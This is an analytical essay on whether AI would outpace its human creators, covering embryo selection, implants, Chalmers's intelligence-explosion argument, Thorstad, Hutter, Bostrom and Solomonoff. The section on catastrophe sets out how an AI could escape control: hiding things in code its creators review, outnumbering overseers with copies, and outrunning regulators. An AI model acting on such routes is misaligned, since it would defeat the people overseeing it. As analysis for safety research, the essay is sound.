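The delay is a bigger obstacle than the size of the gain. A child whose parents select an embryo in 2026 will not be doing research until about 2050. Researchers cannot check the result much earlier either, because the score in the *Charting* study predicts almost nothing in infancy and becomes more accurate as children grow up. Each 25-year generation would have to be about 150 times as capable as the one before it for heredity alone to give the creators a growth rate of 0.2, and a gain of 6 IQ points would not achieve that.

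More powerful methods are still theoretical. *Iterated embryo selection*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes fitting several generations of selection into a fraction of the time one person takes to grow up. Technicians would turn cells from the best embryos into new eggs and sperm, combine these, select again and repeat. Shulman and Bostrom expected embryo selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years, and thought that eggs and sperm made from stem cells could allow very large ones. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* estimates that the iterated method is more than ten years away and would cost $1 million to $100 million, and says it depends on breakthroughs in fundamental biology. Gene editing isn't obviously closer. In SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*, a Herasight representative says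 that editing many genes at once "may be quite a few years away".

Iterated selection would shorten only part of the loop. The embryos could go through ten generations in the laboratory, but the resulting people would still need two decades or more to grow up before they could improve the method. Ord makes a similar point about an AI that keeps rewriting the software around itself without changing the underlying model. That loop is very fast, but he expects it to run out of improvements soon.

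Brain implants would avoid the wait, since an adult can receive one and use it within months. The published evidence is about restoring lost abilities. *AI as IA*, describing implants as of about 2021, reports that people with paralysis use them to control tablets, wheelchairs, speech synthesisers and robotic limbs. Neuralink's 2025 trials were also for people with paralysis. Controlling a computer by thought is very valuable to someone who can't move their hands, but offers a programmer who can type little that a keyboard doesn't. Elon Musk, Neuralink's founder, has said he wants implants to lead eventually to "superhuman intelligence", but Erler and Müller find it much less clear how this would happen. Surgery also carries risks of bleeding, infection and brain damage, which a healthy researcher has less reason to accept than a patient.

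These findings make it unlikely that biology or implants will give AI developers a rapidly growing lead in the next two decades. They show less about the more distant future. Polygenic scores are based on people within the present range of ability, so they are weak evidence about anyone far beyond it. Researchers may also find a fast-acting treatment for adults that can be improved every year, which would shorten the generation time and so change the comparison.

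Small average gains can also matter more than they seem to, because creators come from the top of the distribution. If everybody's IQ rose by 6 points, more than three times as many people would score above 145. That would help AI research, but the gain would come only once per generation, and many of the extra researchers might work on AI and so raise a as well as c. The fastest-growing part of creators' capability today is probably their AI tools, and the effect of those on the result depends on the rule about which tools count.

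### Whom an AI must exceed for a catastrophe

An AI can do great harm without being more capable than anyone, if people put it in charge of something important and it makes a mistake. Comparisons of capability matter when the AI does something that people would try to stop, and the relevant comparison is then with those people.

The creators are in the best position to control an AI because they know its design, have access to the computers, and early on may be the only people who know it exists. To escape their control, the AI needs to be better than they are at the particular tasks that control depends on. If they rely on reading its code, it has to be able to hide something in code that they will read, and its overall level of ability hardly matters.

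Overseers may be other people, such as a safety team, an outside auditor or a regulator, and they may not have the creators' enhancements. An AI at 150 would be less capable than creators at 200 but more capable than an auditor at 100. The auditor could still be effective, because checking work is often easier than doing it, and an auditor with the power to order a shutdown can use it without first having to persuade the AI. But these advantages help only if the auditor has enough time. Ord expects recursive self-improvement to speed up AI capabilities more than safety research, deliberation inside the company or society's ability to respond. If AI progress became ten times as fast, a rule that took a regulator two years to write would be behind by what used to be twenty years of progress. He adds that larger jumps between releases would leave society no chance to learn from the harm done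 by AIs of intermediate ability.

Most people would be neither creators nor overseers, and many might have no enhancements at all. In the earlier case where the AI grows at 0.2 and its creators at 0.3, after 11.5 years the unenhanced are still at 100, the AI is at 1,000 and the creators are at 6,300. By the opener's definition, no intelligence explosion has taken place from the creators' point of view, but the unenhanced have lived through two, one in machines and one in other people.

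Whether people at 100 are safe from the AI depends on the creators, who could presumably stop it. But the creators would have to keep control of every copy, because people at 100 could not resist a stolen one. They would also have to care what happens to everyone else. A small group at 6,300 that owns a machine at 1,000 could do to the rest of humanity most of what people fear from a rogue AI, even though the machine would never have surpassed its makers.

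Such a gap between people could arise even from modest technologies. Erler and Müller expect intellectual augmentation to widen inequality between people who can afford the devices and people who cannot. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* predicts that if only current IVF users selected for intelligence among hundreds of embryos, their children would dominate elite positions in the next generation. AI developers would probably hire from this group.

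To cause a catastrophe, an AI therefore has to get past the most capable people who would notice it in time and be able and willing to act. Their level may be C if the creators are watching, but it may be close to R if the creators are careless or have sold the system to somebody else. Whether the AI succeeds also depends on numbers, which a comparison of individual levels ignores. For example, a few dozen creators at 200 could not watch a million copies of an AI at 150, even though each creator would be more capable than any copy.

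## Chalmers's argument, which uses both standards

The philosopher David Chalmers published his analysis of the intelligence explosion in 2010, three years before the LessWrong thread. He turned Good's few lines into numbered premises, so readers can see which steps depend on a fixed human level and which depend on the level of the machine's builders. He defines three levels of AI.

- AI is at least as intelligent as an average human.
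- AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
- AI++ is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

The argument's three premises are that there will be AI (the equivalence premise), that if there is AI, there will be AI+ (the extension premise), and that if there is AI+, there will be AI++ (the amplification premise). Chalmers allows centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others. All three premises hold only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a war, a shortage of resources or a lack of interest. The opener predicts a lack of interest: nobody would bother to build a superhuman AGI, because enhancing people would pay better. Chalmers thinks that motives are the most likely thing to prevent an explosion, so he and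 the opener disagree less than they seem to.

Chalmers supports the equivalence premise by arguing that the brain is a machine and that people will eventually be able to emulate it. He adds that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. He later relied less on the argument from evolution because Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom had pointed out that we would find ourselves on a planet where intelligence had evolved, however unlikely its evolution was.

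Chalmers's extension premise depends on an extendible method, meaning one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction isn't extendible, because people can't easily improve it to have more intelligent children. Brain emulation may not be either, because a perfect copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Programs and learning algorithms usually can be improved, so Chalmers expects AI+ soon after AI. Improving the method will eventually take a machine past any fixed level within the method's reach. It will take the machine past its creators only if they aren't improving faster, and Chalmers mentions that genetic engineering might one day make reproduction extendible too.

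### Enhanced people as AI+

People could also exceed the present human level by enhancing their brains through genes, drugs, surgery, education or implants. They might do it just by surrounding themselves with better technology, if the extended mind thesis that Chalmers and Andy Clark proposed in 1998 is right. Chalmers saw that this creates a problem for his definitions, because at least in the near term everyone would still call such people human, so in one sense nothing they achieved could be greater than human.

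Chalmers deals with this by stipulating that the baseline is "current human standards", which in a 2010 paper means the standards of people around that year. He also counts anyone whose cognitive system has non-biological parts as artificial, so a person with a good enough implant is AI+.

Suppose the creators in the 2013 dispute had enhanced themselves with implants. Chalmers would say that superhuman AI had arrived with them, whether or not they built an AGI, but the person who opened the dispute would say that it had not arrived and never would. A programmer in 2026 working with an AI assistant might also qualify as AI+, if the two together are more intelligent than anyone in 2010 was with the tools available then.

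Chalmers leaves open whether people with purely biological enhancements count as artificial. If they don't, a person born from a selected embryo could be far above the 2010 baseline without being AI+, while a colleague with the same ability and an implant would be AI+. This distinction is odd if the question is about capability. It matters little in his paper, because he expects enhancement that keeps a biological core to be "at best a first stage in an intelligence explosion". He thinks biological processing is too slow, and brain architecture perhaps too limiting, for such enhancement to go much further.

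The stipulation makes "there is AI+" a poor description of a danger, because it covers both an engineer with an implant and a machine that has nothing in common with people. Chalmers separates these cases when he discusses values. He thinks systems that grow out of human beings will probably keep those people's basic values, while the values of other systems depend on their design.

### From each system to its successor

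The amplification premise puts Good's argument in the form of a mathematical induction, with "any man" read as the machine's designers and a margin added. Let AI1 be the first AI+, let AI0 be its creator, who may be human or artificial, and let δ (delta) be the difference in intelligence between them. Each later system, AI2, AI3 and so on, is created by the one before it and is more intelligent than its creator by at least δ. AI1 is more intelligent than AI0 by δ, so it can create a system, AI2, that is at least δ more intelligent than anything AI0 could create. Since AI0 created AI1, AI2 is at least δ more intelligent than AI1.

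AI2 can do the same, and after enough rounds there is AI++. Every comparison within the loop is between a system and its creator. The argument uses the fixed human baseline only at the start and end. AI1 has to be more intelligent than the most intelligent human for the loop to begin, and AI++ has to be far more intelligent than that person for the argument to reach its conclusion.

Chalmers regards what he calls the proportionality thesis as the most crucial assumption in the argument. This is the thesis that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If every system is 10% more intelligent than its maker, and AI++ means a hundred times human intelligence (his own example of a multiple), getting from human level to AI++ takes 49 generations. Enhanced people who start at twenty times the old human level need only 17, because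 AI++ is still measured against human intelligence in 2010. If AI++ instead meant a hundred times the intelligence of the original creators, the enhanced people would also need 49.

Chalmers also describes how the thesis might fail. A 10% gain might lead to only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Starting from 100, the successive systems are at 110, 115.5, 118.4 and 119.9, and never exceed about 121. However long the sequence continues, every system is better than its creator, but none comes near AI++. The AI researcher Drew McDermott raised this possibility as an objection to the whole argument. Chalmers answered in 2012 that his definition of δ excludes it, because each system has to exceed its creator by at least the original margin. In the example that margin is 10 points and the next gain is only 5.5, so there is no AI2. But the definition doesn't guarantee that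 any machine can build an AI2, which is why he conceded that the success of his arguments may depend largely on the proportionality thesis.

At a discussion in Berkeley, a teacher in the audience offered a parallel to Good's argument. Suppose we train a superteacher, better than any existing teacher at every teaching activity. Training teachers is one of these activities, so the superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Chalmers doubts that we could train a superteacher by extending present methods, and suspects that the limits of the brain would soon bring diminishing returns. The same doubt applies to creators who hope to stay ahead of their machines through better education.

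### When the first AGI is weaker than its makers

Chalmers says that if there is AI+, then there is an AI1 "by definition". This is true if the makers are people with current human intelligence, because a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent of them is also more intelligent than its maker. It is no longer true if the makers have enhanced themselves biologically.

Suppose the average person of 2010 scores 100 on some scale of intelligence and the most intelligent scores 150. Creators who score 200, with no artificial parts, build their first AGI, and it scores 180. This machine is the first AI+, but it is 20 points below its creators. The induction has to start from a system more intelligent than its creator, so it does not start with this machine. Chalmers remarks in passing that if there is no sharp line between AI+ and lesser systems, AI1 can be any AI+ that is more intelligent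 than its creator. That repairs the definition of AI1, but anyone using the argument in this case must still give a reason to think that the creators will at some point build a machine that scores above 200.

The best successor the machine at 180 can build depends on the best machine its creators could have built. In the formal version of the thesis, a system with 90% of another's capability can design at most 90% as well. If 180 was the creators' best, their machine could build nothing above 162, its successor nothing above about 146, and each later generation would also be worse than the last. If the creators could have reached 250 but started with something easier, the machine might be able to build a successor at up to 225, better than both itself and its creators. Chalmers claims proportionality only for chains of rising capability, so applying it to a weaker machine goes beyond what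 he says. But the example shows how an AGI can be less capable than its creators and already past the self-improvement threshold, T.

If people are enhanced with implants, they are themselves the early members of the sequence. AI0 is whoever designed the implants, AI1 is the first person their implants raised above 150, and an AGI at 180 built by these enhanced people would be a side branch. Chalmers's conclusion could still come true through the enhanced people, and if it did, the opener would be right that humans went through the explosion first.

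Purely biological enhancement is slow, so a gap of this kind is unlikely to matter for an AGI built in the next few decades, but it could matter over the centuries that Chalmers allows. The economist Robin Hanson objected that human intelligence was rising anyway, through culture and the Flynn effect, the rise in average IQ scores of about three points a decade. Chalmers replied that this might add 90 points in 300 years, enough for AI+ levels but nowhere near AI++. On that very generous extrapolation, a machine built in 2310 could be more intelligent than anyone alive in 2010 but no more intelligent than the average person of its own time.

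Chalmers notes that the process could also begin with a system far below human level, if that system could improve itself or design better ones. He cites Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machines, a theoretical design for self-improving programs that nobody had implemented. He thinks humans are the clearest case of a system able to start the process, and that it isn't obvious whether anything less intelligent could. This is close to the replier's position in 2013 that human level is sufficient for self-improvement but may not be necessary.

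### Replacing intelligence with a narrower capacity

Some researchers deny that there is any single thing called intelligence, so Chalmers gives a second version of the argument that doesn't assume there is. It uses a cognitive capacity G, such as programming ability, and a quantity G′, the highest level of G that a system can create in another system. Starting from a given system, G is self-amplifying if that system can create another with more G than it has, and if G′ rises at least in proportion to G along the chain of successors. A further capacity H, such as scientific reasoning, rises too if a large enough increase in G always brings some increase in H.

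This version suits the question of creators better than the original. It begins with "Let AI0 be us", and the question is then whether we can build something with more G than we have. Enhanced creators would have to ask this again for themselves, and the answer could differ in either direction, because they would be better designers but would also have a higher level of G to exceed.

How much an explosion in G matters depends on how strongly G correlates with the capacities that people care about or fear. Chalmers expects the correlation to be stronger for science than for happiness, and a measure of intelligence might track calculation better than wisdom. He adds that a weak correlation may be enough, because a system with a lot of G might lack a capacity H and still be able to create another system that has it. For example, a machine that was good at programming but bad at military strategy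 would still be a concern if it could write a program that was good at strategy.

### Thorstad's objection

In his reply, Chalmers was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries on his paper had concentrated on the proportionality thesis. Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) does concentrate on it and, like Chalmers, uses both standards. The abstract describes machines that become orders of magnitude more intelligent than "the average human", while the introduction compares them with their human creators.

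Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but disputes the claim that rapid growth would follow. He thinks such an unusual claim needs unusually good evidence, and gives several reasons to expect growth to slow down. Ideas get harder to find. For example, American regulators approved over forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. A single slow component can hold up a whole process, so speeding up nine-tenths of an algorithm makes it at most ten times as fast. Hardware runs into physical limits. In chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and the modelling of oil reservoirs, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in performance. He adds that fast growth in the past doesn't guarantee fast growth in the future, citing a model from 1960 in which world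 population became infinite in 2026.

Thorstad then turns to Chalmers's only evidence for proportionality, a comparison between Alan Turing and an average person. Chalmers says the difference in their design ability was relatively small, but that it led to a computer rather than nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this samples one moment, very early in the history of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He also argues that Chalmers confuses intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and much worse at designing computers. He adds that the difference between Turing and an average person may not have been small, and that it isn't clear Turing's computers could design anything.

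These criticisms of the Turing example are right, and they leave the thesis with little direct support. But the outcome still depends on how fast returns diminish. The next table extends Chalmers's example, with a first gain of 10% in every row.

| Each gain, compared with the one before | Highest level reached, with AI0 at 1 |
|---|---|
| Half as large (10%, 5%, 2.5%) | 1.2 |
| 95% as large | 7 |
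| 98% as large | About 130 |
| The same | No limit |

Returns diminish in the first three rows, but in the third the process still passes a hundred times the starting level. Chalmers allowed for diminishing returns by restricting his thesis to a limited number of generations. Thorstad's examples show that returns diminish in many fields, but they don't show which row describes AI research.

The amount of research can also grow. Thorstad reports that the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, while Moore's law continued because companies spent far more on research. A human field eventually runs out of money and researchers. If AI systems do the research, each advance may provide more researchers for the next one, and growth speeds up if the added researchers outweigh the increasing difficulty. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025) model mathematically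 when this happens in *Rebooting the Singularity*. The usual measure, r, is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort, and a value above 1 favours acceleration. One estimate they use, for algorithms that solve a standard kind of optimisation problem, is 1.66. The 90% interval discussed alongside it, after correction of a misplaced decimal, runs from 0.82 to 2.42, so r could be below 1.

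The same reader doubted that adding copies of an AI helps as much as adding human researchers, and thought that a company staffed by copies of one excellent engineer would have all her blind spots. The reply was that copies can retrain and develop new ideas, whereas a company that keeps hiring people from a limited pool of talent has to accept weaker candidates. Both effects are real, but nobody has measured either with thousands of copies.

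More recent evidence on performance is less favourable to Thorstad than the evidence he had. Genewein and colleagues cite the International AI Safety Report as evidence of faster progress on many recent benchmarks, which suggests that capabilities have lately grown more than linearly over time. They estimate that effective compute, which combines better hardware, higher spending and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. Much of that growth comes from spending, which cannot keep rising at this rate, so it is weak evidence about what happens after machines take over the research. They also call sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption, citing Thorstad.

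In their other reply, Kirk-Giannini and Davidson separate a weak version of the hypothesis from the strong one, and argue that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for safety. The creator-relative standard supports them. Thorstad's doubts concern machines a thousand or more times as intelligent as people, but even in the top row of the table, the machines end up 20% more capable than their makers. If control depends on the makers being more capable, they have already lost control in the first generation. Thorstad's point that ideas get harder to find doesn't protect the makers either, since he says the difficulty lies in the problem and affects any researcher, human or artificial.

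### Insiders and outsiders

The opener said that an intelligence explosion wouldn't feel like one to people going through it. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter had suggested something similar a year earlier in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), a response to Chalmers. Hutter agrees with nearly all of Chalmers's analysis and asks who would be able to notice the explosion. He calls unaccelerated biological humans "outsiders" and the software minds taking part "insiders", and imagines the insiders living in a virtual world.

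Suppose faster computers speed up the insiders and everything around them a thousandfold. They notice no change among themselves, because their clocks and colleagues have sped up too. If they look out at the real world, an outsider who takes a minute to answer a question seems to take almost 17 hours. Outsiders appear slower, in Hutter's words, "but not dumber". If the speed increases hyperbolically, the insiders live through an endless future in a finite time outside, and the outside world seems to them to come to a halt.

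Outsiders at first see minds that work faster and faster. They can record what happens and study it in slow motion, but they fall further behind, and eventually their recording equipment can't keep up. Hutter thinks they might eventually see only noise, partly because perfectly compressed information looks random to anyone who can't decode it. This scenario assumes that the insiders only make better use of a fixed amount of matter. If they also turn more matter into computers, the outsiders have to compete with them for resources and will probably lose.

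An outsider judges the insiders by the fixed standard of an unaccelerated human, while an insider judges them by contemporaries who have also sped up. Hutter argues that both may miss an intelligence explosion. This is stronger than the opening claim, and it depends on uniform acceleration. Enhanced creators in the ordinary world could still compare themselves with slow trains, unenhanced relatives and their old exam papers. Chalmers similarly replies to Hutter that the insiders' world would probably contain some unaccelerated processes, and that better algorithms, unlike faster hardware, would make a difference insiders could notice. He also expects even an inward explosion to have effects outside, though he agrees that outsiders are unlikely to observe all of it.

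According to Hutter, brain implants don't remove the difference between the two groups for long. The artificial part of an augmented brain can keep growing while the biological part cannot, so the person either falls behind or becomes, in effect, software. On that view, the creators of the 2013 thread could stay ahead of their machines only by becoming very similar to them.

When Chalmers's induction begins also depends on whether speed counts as intelligence. He assumes that an increase in speed alone is not an increase in intelligence. Suppose the creators' first AGI is an emulation of one of them that runs a thousand times as fast. It does nearly three years of work in a day, but on this assumption it is exactly as intelligent as its maker, so δ is zero and it isn't AI1. Hutter agrees that speed and intelligence differ, but finds no clear boundary between them. If an agent speeds up and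 its surroundings don't, it has more time to think about each decision, and its decisions should improve, at least until it has made the most of the information it has. Chalmers concedes that the boundary is hard to draw. His example is a being that achieves in one second what the hundreds of geniuses of the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. He thinks that even if the being differs from us only in speed, it is about as far above us as we are above a dog.

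### A scale that refers to no human

Hutter's answer to the question of what would explode is universal intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The Legg-Hutter score, which he developed with Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, measures it. An agent π gets the score

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over every computable environment μ. V is the reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale that keeps the total between 0 and 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, so each additional bit halves its weight.

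In a simple example, three environments have K equal to 1, 2 and 3, and therefore weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. An AI scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 in them, and its creators score 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. The AI is more intelligent, with a weighted total of 0.61 to the creators' 0.59. But if the third environment is the one in which agents design AI, the creators score nine times as high at that task, and the AI can't improve on their work. So a definition of intelligence that doesn't refer to people does not show who is past T, and Chalmers's G is a better guide to that.

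The scale has an upper limit. Hutter describes a theoretical agent, AIXI, that gets the highest possible score but that no computer can run. Taken literally, this limit rules out an explosion in the score, just as nobody can become infinitely good at noughts and crosses. It also means that no machine could be a hundred times as intelligent as a person who scored more than 0.01. Changing the scale can make an explosion possible again. For instance, 1/(1 − Υ), where Υ is the score, goes to infinity as Υ approaches 1. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible for a game such as chess, but says that among near-perfect competitors a tiny advantage might decide everything. Chalmers had already admitted that for any measure on which his argument works, there will almost certainly be a rescaled one on which it fails.

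Nobody knows where humans are on this scale. Hutter doubts that we are close to the top but can't rule it out. No program can compute an agent's exact score across all environments, so neither the creators nor their AI could find out exactly how far apart they were. The scale also depends partly on human choices, because a program's length varies with the language it's written in.

*From AGI to ASI* (June 2026), by Genewein and colleagues including Hutter and Legg, places its definitions on a scale of universal intelligence. AIXI is at the top and is defined without reference to humans. AGI and superintelligence are lower on the scale and keep their human reference points, in the present and in 2010. They are the only levels that anyone could hope to test. The report also allows the tasks to be limited to those of "current and future human interest", which would make the scale itself depend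 on what people care about now and later.

Genewein and colleagues say that because AIXI is a learning algorithm, it should be compared with an AI's design and training method, judged over a lifetime of learning, and not with a model that has finished training. If the same rule applied to people, better schools and textbooks would leave a person's universal intelligence unchanged, because they alter what the brain learns from and not how it learns. Embryo selection might raise it. The creators of 2026 would then be about as intelligent as those of 2010 or 1910, even though they can do more. Their universal intelligence would hardly change for most of the period in which C, the capability that actually goes into building an AI, was rising fastest.

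## Bostrom's baselines fixed at 2014, and creators counted as a community

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave his human standard an explicit date. In *The kinetics of an intelligence explosion*, the fourth chapter of his book *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014), he asks how long a human-level machine would take to become far more intelligent than all of humanity. He plots the capability of the most advanced AI system as a curve rising over time and marks four levels on it.

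- The human baseline is the effective intellectual capability of a representative adult who has the information sources and technological aids currently available in developed countries. The "takeoff" begins when a machine reaches it.
- The civilization baseline is the combined intellectual capability of all of humanity.
- Strong superintelligence is a level vastly greater than that. Reaching it completes the takeoff.
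- Crossover is the point after which the system's improvement comes mainly from its own actions and no longer from the work of others.

Bostrom takes the human baseline to be "fixed—anchored to the year 2014, say", even if people have become more capable by the time a machine reaches it. The word "say" suggests that any recent year would have done. For the civilization baseline, he defines strong superintelligence relative to "contemporary humanity". This could mean the people alive when the machine reaches that level, but because the phrase comes right after the other two definitions, it most naturally means the people of 2014. Chalmers had tied his baseline to "current human standards" four years earlier.

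The representative adult of 2014 has a search engine and a smartphone, but no language model that can write a program or summarise a report. An office worker in 2026 who uses such a model well may already be above the human baseline.

Bostrom does not tie crossover to a date. He calls it a "variable level" because it depends on how much work other people are doing on the system. His chart therefore uses a fixed standard for three of its levels and defines the fourth, crossover, relative to the system's creators.

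### Optimization power and recalcitrance

Bostrom analyses the speed of the takeoff with a simple formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance.

Optimization power is the design effort applied to making the system more intelligent, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is the inverse of the system's responsiveness, so it is high when a lot of skilled work brings little improvement. Bostrom calls the formula qualitative until somebody specifies how to measure its quantities.

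Bostrom divides optimization power into contributions from the system, the project building it, and the rest of the world, which includes chipmakers and academic computer scientists. The system reaches crossover when its contribution exceeds the other two combined "across all significant dimensions of improvement". An AI that wrote all its own software would not meet this condition while people were still making its chips faster.

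A system can be past T, the self-improvement threshold, without being past crossover. If ten thousand engineers are improving it, its own work may hardly affect the pace. Crossover also doesn't require much capability if nobody else is helping. A weak AI that slowly improves itself on an abandoned computer is past crossover, and would drop below it again if engineers found the computer and joined in.

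To show why crossover matters, Bostrom supposes that constant effort from outside doubles a system's capability every 18 months, and that recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to capability. By crossover, the total effort has doubled, and the next doubling of capability takes only 7.5 months. Capability has grown a thousandfold after 17.9 months and becomes infinite in the equation after 18, though Bostrom expects physical limits to stop the growth before then.

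In his other example, every project in a race needs nine months to get from the human baseline to crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead finishes three months before its rival reaches crossover. Bostrom thinks this could let the leader disable its competitors and take permanent control.

Bostrom also gives reasons to expect people to improve slowly, which helps explain why he was content to hold the human baselines fixed. Better diet and public health have already brought most of their gains in all but the poorest countries. Drugs and genetic selection might become easier to improve for a while and then harder again, and selected embryos take years to become adults. A vast effort to make organisations and networks more efficient raises humanity's total capacity by perhaps a couple of percent a year.

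If the takeoff lasts a few days or years, people will barely change during it, and a fixed baseline is accurate enough. But fixing the baseline at 2014, as Bostrom does, also leaves out any improvement before the takeoff begins. If humanity's capacity grew 2% a year, it would be about 27% above the civilization baseline in 2026 and twice the baseline in 2049.

### Whether the baselines should rise

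Within weeks, a reader pointed out the difference between the fixed and variable levels. Commenting on *Superintelligence 6*, the October 2014 instalment of an online reading group on the book, the reader said that if civilization were also improving, through cognitive enhancement, technology or better institutions, the crossover point would rise but the line for strong superintelligence would not. An AI could then in principle reach strong superintelligence before crossover.

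This is correct, and a simple numerical example shows how far civilization would have to improve. In the example, the capability of all humanity in 2014 is 1, and strong superintelligence begins at 100, an assumed figure because Bostrom gives none. The example also assumes that a unit of capability improves the AI equally whether it comes from the AI or from outside.

| Capability of the outside world | Share of it spent on improving the AI | Share of the AI's own capability spent on improving itself | Level at which the AI reaches crossover |
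|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 100% | 0.1 |
| 20 | 10% | 100% | 2 |
| 1,500 | 10% | 100% | 150 |
| 20 | 10% | 1% | 200 |

An AI that works only on itself can reach 100 before crossover only if the help from outside exceeds 100, which means the helpers together would have to be strongly superintelligent by the standard of 2014. If the AI uses 99% of its capability for other work, such as serving customers, a twentyfold improvement in the outside world's capability is enough. That improvement could come from competing AI systems, which are also part of the outside world, instead of enhanced people.

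Raising the crossover level doesn't necessarily delay crossover, since the people who raise it may also improve the AI faster. The reading group's post compares two projects that begin at a tenth of the world's size and grow at the same pace. One produces all its own inputs, while the other gets most of its improvements from the world. The self-sufficient project reaches infinity far sooner, and the other crosses over only when it is as large as the world.

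With Bostrom's falling recalcitrance and initial growth of 10% a year, the self-sufficient project reaches infinity after 10 years. The project that gets help from the outside world reaches crossover after about 19 years and infinity after 26. The next table shows how this second project does if the outside world also grows.

| Growth rate of the world | AI's level at crossover | Years until crossover |
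|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 18.8 |
| 0.02 | 1.4 | 18.1 |
| 0.1 | 4.2 | 14.3 |

The faster the world grows, the more capable the AI must become to outdo it, but the sooner it does so. The same applies to creators who enhance themselves and then work on their AI. They could delay crossover only by using their extra ability for something else or by becoming much more capable before they started on the AI.

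Someone replying to the comment went further and argued that all the baselines should rise, quoting Bostrom's phrase "currently available" and pointing out that information sources, technological aids and ways of communicating improve over time. People would come to take their improved tools for granted, and a team equipped with them would count as strongly superintelligent by the standards of 2014. This misreads the book, because two sentences later Bostrom fixes the baseline at 2014, whatever happens to people afterwards. It may well be right, though, as a prediction of how people will use the word "superintelligence".

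The choice of baseline can change how fast a takeoff appears. Suppose an AI matches humanity's 2014 capability and then grows at a rate of 0.5 per year, while the threshold for strong superintelligence starts at 100 times that capability. The AI reaches the threshold in about 9 years if it stays fixed, but in about 23 if it rises with humanity at 0.3 per year. Bostrom classes a takeoff lasting months or years as moderate and one lasting decades as slow, so the same AI's takeoff could be classed as either, depending on the baseline.

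Bostrom cares about these classes because they indicate how much time people have to respond. For that purpose, a rising baseline is often better, since more capable people can do more in the same time. One member of the reading group could imagine two days allowing substantially more deliberation fifty years from now, if people had better technology for gathering and discussing information. This would not help anyone who lacked the technology.

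Fixed baselines are better for checking forecasts. If two people disagree in 2014 about when a machine will reach the human baseline, they need a test that will still mean the same thing in 2040. Fixed baselines also suit questions about what a machine can do to the physical world. A level of intelligence that is enough to design a new pathogen remains enough however much people improve, although better medicine may make the pathogen less dangerous.

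### One computer scientist or all of them

The 2013 commenters wrote of an AGI "more capable than its creators" without saying whether it had to exceed each of them or all of them together. Crossover requires the AGI to outdo their combined contribution. Ray Solomonoff, whose model of ever faster machines Ord uses, had already separated these comparisons in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), which described seven milestones.

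| Milestone | What it consists of |
|---|---|
| A | The Dartmouth summer study group of 1956, where modern AI research began |
| B | A general theory of problem solving |
| C | A machine that can usefully work on improving itself |
| D | A machine that can read almost any English text and store what it learns in a usable form |
| E | A machine with problem-solving capacity near that of a human, in the fields it is designed for |
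| F | A machine with a capacity near that of the computer science community |
| G | A machine with a capacity many times that of the community |

Solomonoff thought B was the bottleneck and could take from 1 to 50 years. C and D might follow within five or ten years, and E a few years after that. So he expected machines to start doing useful work on themselves (C) before they could match a person (E). In the report's terms, he placed something close to T below human level.

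To get from E to F, he proposed making copies. He put the number of creative scientists and engineers responsible for progress in computer science at several thousand at most, and thought that people could build ten thousand duplicates of the first E machine in about ten years. After that the machines would speed up the fall in computing costs, which would pay for more machines. His two equations, with the letters changed to avoid confusion with R and A, are

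dn/dt = s × x and d(ln x)/dt = k × n.

Here n is the size of the computer science community, human and artificial, with the human part set at 1. s is the amount spent on artificial scientists each year, and x is how much computing power a dollar buys. The constant k is chosen so that the human community alone halves the cost of computing every four years. Once artificial scientists have doubled the size of the community, the cost halves every two years.

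For any positive level of spending, n reaches infinity at a finite date. If the yearly budget would buy a tenth of the human community's capacity at the starting price, this takes about 11 years. It takes less than five years with a budget ten times as large, and about 21 years with one a tenth as large.

Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the computing power of a human brain cost ten million dollars in 1985. Hardware equal to ten thousand brains would then have cost 100 billion dollars, but only 100 million after forty years of repeated halving. With spending of ten million dollars a year from then on, the equations reach infinity about 11 years later, around 2036. He took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down near that point, and settled for a growth factor of at least 100, which is Milestone G. He admitted that he expected costs to keep falling partly out of faith based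 on past performance.

The machines together contribute as much as the human community when n is 2. With the middle budget, this takes a little over five years, nearly halfway to the infinity. For most of that time, each machine could be as good as any computer scientist while the machines together contributed less than the people.

The gap between one person and the community can be very large. Suppose 5,000 people with an average ability of 1 and a best of 3 are improving an AI whose ability is 10, more than three times that of its best designer. A single copy adds only 10 to their 5,000, or 0.2%, so crossover requires more than 500 copies. If the designers doubled their ability by enhancing themselves, crossover would require more than 1,000 copies, even though each copy would still be more capable than the best designer, who would then be at 6.

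Adding up abilities like this may underestimate a large machine. In an afterthought to his paper, Solomonoff wrote that it is better to have "two experts in the same head than two in the same room". Scientists exchange ideas slowly and mostly in words, while each part of a machine could quickly access all the others. He therefore expected a machine with n times the processing capacity to be much more than n times as productive. If productivity rose with the power 1.5 of capacity, a machine would need the capacity of only about 290 people to match 5,000. He added that he might also have underestimated the hardware cost of matching one human by a factor of 3 to 10, which would partly offset this gain.

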